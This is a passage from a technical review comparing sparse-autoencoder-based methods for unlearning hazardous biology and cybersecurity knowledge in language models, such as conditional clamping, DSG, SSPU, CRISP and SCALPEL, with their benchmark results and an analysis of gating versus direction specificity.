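No published study appears to compare neurons with SAE latents on WMDP-Bio, and *SAEBench* has no neuron baseline for unlearning. Farrell's results show that clamping latents was less specific than RMU on one measure, but not whether neurons would have done better or worse than latents. The closest evidence is Li and Subramani's experiment, in which ablating neurons and ablating latents did similar damage to other tasks. But they set both kinds of unit to zero, and zeroing a latent had no effect on the bat question.

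A fair test on WMDP-Bio would have to let the neurons take negative values too and include questions on virology and general biology, where damage is most likely.

Unlike clamping, pruning changes the weights. Farrell and colleagues suggest using their clamps in models that users can reach only through a company's servers. *Dissecting Language Models* hypothesizes that pruning is more likely to remove an unwanted behaviour than to hide it. If so, a developer who plans to release a model's weights might accept more side effects from pruning than from a clamp.

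## Attempts to make SAE-based unlearning more specific

Farrell's clamps changed a latent wherever it was active, even in text that had little to do with dangerous biology. Later methods apply the clamp under stricter conditions, use the SAE to guide a change to the model's weights, or train a new SAE for the unlearning task. Most did less damage than plain clamping. But several work mainly by leaving unrelated text alone, so the improvement doesn't show that the latents' directions disturb other features less.

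### Conditional clamping

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues tested two conditional clamps on the base version of Gemma-2 2B. They used a public SAE at layer 7 and compared how often each latent was active in WMDP's dangerous and harmless biology papers. They discarded latents that were active more often than a small threshold in the harmless papers. From the rest, they kept the few that were most often active in the dangerous ones.

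Their first method, Clamp Prime, clamps a chosen latent wherever its activation exceeds a small positive threshold, instead of wherever it is above zero. The second, Refusal Clamp, responds when any chosen latent exceeds the threshold, but instead clamps a different latent whose automatically generated description mentions refusal. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best run of each method.

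| Gemma-2 2B | WMDP-Bio (lower is better) | MMLU, four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Both clamps unlearned more than RMU, the fine-tuning method, but they also lowered MMLU accuracy, while RMU did not. Khoriaty's group ranks the methods by the share of MMLU accuracy kept times the share of WMDP accuracy lost, counting only accuracy above guessing. Refusal Clamp scores 0.82, RMU 0.81 and Clamp Prime 0.80. These differences are too small to show that either clamp is more specific than RMU.

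Refusal Clamp seems to lower the WMDP score by disrupting the model whenever the biology latents are active. It sets the refusal latent to −500, which pushes the model away from refusing, so the low score doesn't come from the model declining to answer. The refusal latent's direction also has no obvious connection with biology.

### Dynamic SAE Guardrails

A clamp that checks one token at a time can still alter how the model processes the word "virus" in a history book. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, by Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which checks the whole prompt before clamping.

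To choose latents, they compute each latent's average squared activation on the text to forget and on the text to keep, and divide the first by the second. They take the latents in the top 5 or 10 per cent by this ratio, then keep those with the highest averages on the text to forget, usually 20 of them. For a prompt $x$ with $T$ tokens, the gate depends on

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\text{number of tokens on which at least one chosen latent is active}}{T}.$$

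If $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the gate opens and DSG clamps all the chosen latents to $-c$ at every token, including tokens where they were inactive. Otherwise, DSG leaves the latents unchanged. The threshold is usually the 95th percentile of $\rho$ over Wikipedia passages, so about 5 per cent of those passages would open the gate.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.6 and a prompt asks how a virus enters a host cell. If 28 of its 40 tokens activate a chosen latent, $\rho$ is 0.7 and DSG clamps the latents at all 40 tokens. A second prompt asks how the influenza pandemic of 1918 affected troop movements. Only 6 of its 50 tokens activate a chosen latent, so $\rho$ is 0.12 and DSG does not intervene, whereas a token-level clamp would have altered those six tokens.

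These invented prompts also show two weaknesses. The virus question is ordinary school biology, but it receives the full edit. If the same 40 tokens followed 360 tokens of unrelated text, $\rho$ would fall to 0.07 and the gate would stay closed.

On WMDP-Bio, the chat version of Gemma-2 2B kept 29.6 per cent of its original correct answers after DSG, compared with 50.0 per cent after RMU and 59.2 per cent after the ordinary clamp. On the cybersecurity questions, WMDP-Cyber, it kept 26.7, 88.0 and 52.7 per cent respectively. All these settings preserved at least 99 per cent of the MMLU answers. Muhamed's group tried 48 settings for DSG and 280 for RMU, so more tuning does not explain DSG's lead.

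MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, is a harder test because the material to keep is closely related to the material to forget. In its Books part, a model has to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it knows from a fan encyclopaedia about them. In its News part, it has to forget one set of BBC articles but remember another. The table gives scores for answering questions about each set.

| Method | Books: forget | Books: keep | News: forget | News: keep |
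|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 33.9 | 35.3 | 29.5 | 26.8 |
| Gradient difference | 21.6 | 23.7 | 0.7 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 32.6 | 37.1 | 26.6 | 26.4 |
| DSG | 1.8 | 37.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 |

Gradient difference is a fine-tuning method that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. DSG did much better than both alternatives. It was less thorough at removing verbatim text, which the model still reproduced about 55 per cent as well as before. The News result is surprising because the two sets come from the same distribution of articles, and it is unclear what difference between them the latents responded to.

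DSG's rule for choosing latents is better suited to zeroing them than to clamping them at a negative value, as DSG does. Under a simplified model in the paper, zeroing a latent changes the output in proportion to its squared activation, $f^2$, so a latent with a high ratio mainly affects the text to forget. Clamping it to $-c$ changes the output in proportion to $(f+c)^2$ instead. With $c=500$, the setting that worked best, this quantity is 260,100 for a latent with an activation of 10 and 250,000 for an inactive one. The edit is therefore almost as large where the latent is inactive, so nearly all of the selectivity has to come from the gate.

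### Guiding weight changes with an SAE

As with the French latent, anyone with access to the model's weights can switch off a clamp and may recover the knowledge. Two methods from 2025 avoid this by changing the weights and using an SAE to choose what to change.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, call their method SSPU. They score latents as DSG does, then collect the decoder vectors of those most and least active on the text to forget. Each collection spans a subspace, one "relevant" to the topic and one "irrelevant". Training minimises

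$$\lVert h'(x_f)-c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert h'(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_p\big\lVert (I-UU^\top)(p-p_0)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_f$ is text to forget, $x_r$ is text to keep, and $h$ and $h'$ are the activations before and after the weight change. The first two terms are RMU's, except that the random vector $c$ now lies in the irrelevant subspace. The third term penalises any change to a weight vector, from $p_0$ to $p$, that falls outside the relevant subspace, whose perpendicular unit directions are the columns of $U$.

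Wang's group tested SSPU on the chat version of Gemma-2 2B. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |
| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.1 | 50.9 | 46.4 | 0.8 |
| One latent, strength −200 | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
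| One latent, strength −500 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SSPU did slightly less damage than RMU on two of the three general tests and slightly more on the third, MMLU. Its lead on WMDP-Cyber is hard to interpret, because random guessing would score 25. The latent baseline is also much weaker than DSG. According to the paper's formula, the baseline adds a multiple of one decoder vector to every activation, whether or not the latent is active.

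It is unclear whether the two subspaces separate the topics. Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as perpendicular to all the relevant directions, but they build the two subspaces separately, and nothing in the construction makes them perpendicular. Their best version used 1,024 latents. If each subspace has 1,024 of the model's 2,304 dimensions and the subspaces are otherwise random, a vector in one would have about 44 per cent of its squared length in the other.

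The same arithmetic shows why a lasting edit can spread further than a gated one. If every weight change lies in the relevant subspace, on the side of the matrix that reads the residual stream, the edit changes only the response to the part of an activation in that subspace. But the edit has no threshold, and even a random activation would have 44 per cent of its squared length there. The second term of the objective limits the damage on text that resembles the training examples, which came from Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees similar protection for other abilities. A gated edit does protect them when its gate is closed, as long as the method also keeps the SAE's reconstruction error.

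Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use the SAE differently. They choose latents that are active on many more tokens in the target text than in the text to keep, and whose total activation is also much higher there. They then fine-tune the model with LoRA to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[f_i(h')+\lambda \bar f(h')\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{keep}}\lVert h'-h\rVert^2+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fluency}}\lVert h'-h\rVert^2 .$$

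The first term is low when the chosen latents are inactive on the target text. In this term, $\bar f$ is the average activation of all latents. The second term keeps activations on harmless text close to the original ones. The third term does the same for 20 sentences on harmless topics near the target, to keep the model fluent.

For biology, Ashuach's group used general biology papers as the text to keep and tested for side effects with school and college biology questions. This is a much stricter test than questions on history and geography. They compared their method with RMU and with ELM, which trains the model to treat dangerous text as though it were about something harmless, and tried 200 settings for each method.

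| Model and method | WMDP-Bio | Ordinary biology | All of MMLU | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, no edit | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2 2B, no edit | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

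On Llama, CRISP unlearned more than RMU and lost 2.7 points on ordinary biology, compared with 9.1 for RMU. On Gemma, it unlearned slightly less than RMU but lost under one point, compared with 6.5 for RMU. This is good evidence that an SAE can help separate dangerous biology from the rest. However, Llama's fluency on harmless prompts about the topic fell by more than a third, which multiple-choice accuracy does not show.

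On cybersecurity, CRISP's advantage was smaller. For Llama, accuracy on ordinary computer science was 53 per cent after CRISP and 55 per cent after RMU. The scores are all whole numbers, which suggests the test had about 100 questions, so this difference means little.

Some of the latents CRISP suppressed in Gemma covered more than one topic. Neuronpedia describes one as about flowers, but it is also active on text about viral replication. Another is active on text about financial crises, poisoning and terrorism. The biology training does not specifically protect text about flowers or finance, although the small changes in MMLU scores suggest that any damage on those topics was limited.

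CRISP's objective does not use the decoder vectors. It trains the model until the encoder no longer responds, so its results do not show whether the decoder directions interfere with other features. The same objective could use MLP neuron activations instead of latent activations, but Ashuach and colleagues did not test this.

A weight edit can still need careful tuning. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried twelve settings for unlearning in a diffusion language model, which writes by repeatedly filling in masked text. Only one met every criterion, including limits on how much MMLU accuracy fell, how much loss rose on text the model should still handle well, and how often answers were empty. Even with that setting, the model gave empty answers to 7 of 25 cybersecurity questions. None of its answers to 51 MMLU questions were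 empty, but those questions had also helped to select the setting. The result comes from a single training run.

### Training an SAE for the unlearning task

All of these methods use SAEs trained to reconstruct activations. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that this is a poor objective for unlearning something narrow, such as the facts about one person. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated parts, the reconstruction loss is

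$$\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j),$$

where $E_j$ is the average squared length of part $j$ and $C_j$ is the fraction of it that the SAE captures. Improving a large part therefore pays better than improving a small one.

They estimated that, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three strongest directions in background text carried 329 times as much variance as the three strongest directions left in the text to be forgotten after removing the background ones. At that ratio, capturing another 1 per cent of the background variance lowers the loss more than three times as much as capturing all of the target variance.

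Their method, SCALPEL, adds a contrastive loss. They first write many versions of each fact through paraphrase and translation into other languages and back. For a token $i$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{j\in P}e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{j\in P}e^{s_{ij}/T}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{s_{ij}/T}} ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the latent activations on two tokens, weighted by the lengths of the decoder vectors, and $T$ is a constant. The set $P$ contains tokens about the same person, and $N$ contains background tokens. The loss is low when one person's tokens activate the same latents and background text activates others. SCALPEL also reserves a block of latents for shared structure and never removes anything from that block.

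SCALPEL unlearns by subtracting a multiple of each chosen latent's contribution from the original activation, which preserves the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Zehavi's group reports that replacing activations with the SAE's full reconstruction harmed performance on the text that unlearning was meant to leave unaffected, even before they removed any latents.

SCALPEL was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. A random subset of the authors, the forget set, is to be forgotten and the rest kept, so the two groups don't differ in topic. The table gives the best margin each method reached during tuning. The margin is the average probability of correct answers about authors outside the forget set, minus the average for those in it.

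| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 1B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE, no separate block | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

The contrastive loss improved the SAE's results greatly, but only to the level of fine-tuning. In the final tests, with five training runs per model, SCALPEL again did much better than the standard SAE and was competitive with the fine-tuning methods RMU and gradient difference. Unlike the standard SAE, SCALPEL was trained with labels that mark what to separate.

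Zehavi and colleagues also measured how selective the latents were by dividing a latent's average activation on the target by its average on background text. In Qwen, the five best latents per author averaged about 1.9 for the standard SAE, 4.0 for the plain contrastive SAE and 24.5 for SCALPEL. Because the edit is proportional to the activation, a latent with a score of 1.9 is edited on average about half as strongly on background text as on the target, while one with a score of 24.5 is edited about 4 per cent as strongly.

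This score ignores the decoder vector's direction. For the same amount of forgetting, removing higher-scoring latents generally did less harm to the facts the model was meant to keep. But latents with similar scores could have different effects, which the group suggests is because their directions differ.

### Good detection or little interference?

*Sam Marks's Shortform* discussed a case study by Tilde Research that used SAE latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for matching text) in code. One objection in the replies, which also applies to unlearning, was that the edit unsurprisingly did less damage than an instruction present in every prompt, because it had no effect when the latent was inactive. On this view, its success depended on how well the encoder worked as a classifier.

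Someone asked in reply whether clamping a latent to zero is always conditional in this sense. The answer was that it is, and that removing a direction is too, because the amount subtracted depends on the activation. On this view, both should do little damage when the feature is absent, whereas steering probably always has side effects. This is roughly right, except that projecting out a direction also weakens features that overlap with it.

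The damage to unrelated text is roughly

$$\text{average damage}=q\,D,$$

where $q$ is the share of harmless prompts that receive the edit and $D$ is the average damage to those prompts. Suppose that one method edits 1 per cent of harmless prompts and costs 50 points of accuracy on them, and another edits every prompt and costs 5 points. The first loses half a point overall and looks ten times as specific, although its edit is ten times as destructive where it applies. Only $D$ depends on how much the direction interferes with other features.

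DSG's results fit this account. Muhamed's group clamped the same latents with and without the gate. Without it, clamps stronger than −100 removed the dangerous knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. With the gate and 10 or 20 latents clamped, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent at every strength up to 500. The gate would not have been needed if the directions had been free of interference. MMLU accuracy is a poor measure of the damage done when the gate opens. With DSG, the model missed 2 of 305 questions, both about human ageing. If the gate opened on only three questions, the edit could have severely damaged performance on those three.

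Another comparison supports the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues added the decoder vector of a single cybersecurity latent to every activation, the model's score on mathematics problems fell to zero. One version of DSG, which chose latents only by their descriptions, used 20 latents behind a gate, including one with the same number and description. It still outperformed RMU and the ordinary clamp. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the direction itself can evidently cause damage.

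The version that used descriptions could have passed the test even if its gate blocked all of biology. Its biology latents had descriptions such as "Scientific terms and concepts related to biology", so they probably respond to harmless biology as well. The only biology in that experiment's MMLU questions was human ageing.

The choice of direction still matters to some extent. In Farrell's control experiment, random directions did worse than the chosen ones in one of the two models. In SCALPEL, latents with similar selectivity also had different effects. But Refusal Clamp, which uses some latents to detect biology and edits a different one, suggests that the detector and the direction can be chosen separately. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the best directions for detecting a concept generally differed from the best ones for steering.

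None of these unlearning experiments used the latents' gate to control an intervention on a neuron or an ordinary dense direction. Tilde Research compared its latents with directions from supervised probes but, as Marks describes it, the probes replaced the latents for both detection and steering.

Outside unlearning, researchers have put gates on dense directions. *GAPS* (2026) describes two such methods. CAST steers only when the activation is aligned closely enough with a second direction, which represents the condition for steering, and DSAS scales the steering by a probe's output. GAPS itself gates each hidden dimension separately, steering it only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted concept than of the wanted one. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), steering a model to say that some mathematics problems are unsolvable also made it give up on many that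 it could solve. Steering only at tokens where a probe's output exceeded 0.5 greatly reduced this side effect, so a gate can make a direction more specific without an SAE.

A gate may also help simply because it makes edits less frequent. *VERS* (2026) tested this while steering a reasoning model to use fewer tokens on doubting its own work. A probe-based gate skipped steering when the doubt seemed useful. Accuracy was 86.75 per cent with this gate and 87.75 per cent with random skipping, which also saved more tokens. DSG's gate does more than make edits less frequent, because a gate that opened at random would leave most of the dangerous questions unedited.

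A fair test would use the same gate for every intervention and vary only the edit applied when it opens, which could use decoder vectors, an averaged direction, MLP neurons or random directions. The experimenter would have to match the amount of forgetting across interventions and measure the damage on harmless prompts that open the gate, such as questions about ordinary virology. Matching the interventions' strengths on neutral text would not be enough, because *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that a gate that is more open on the task than on neutral text allows a larger edit on the task for the same apparent side effect.
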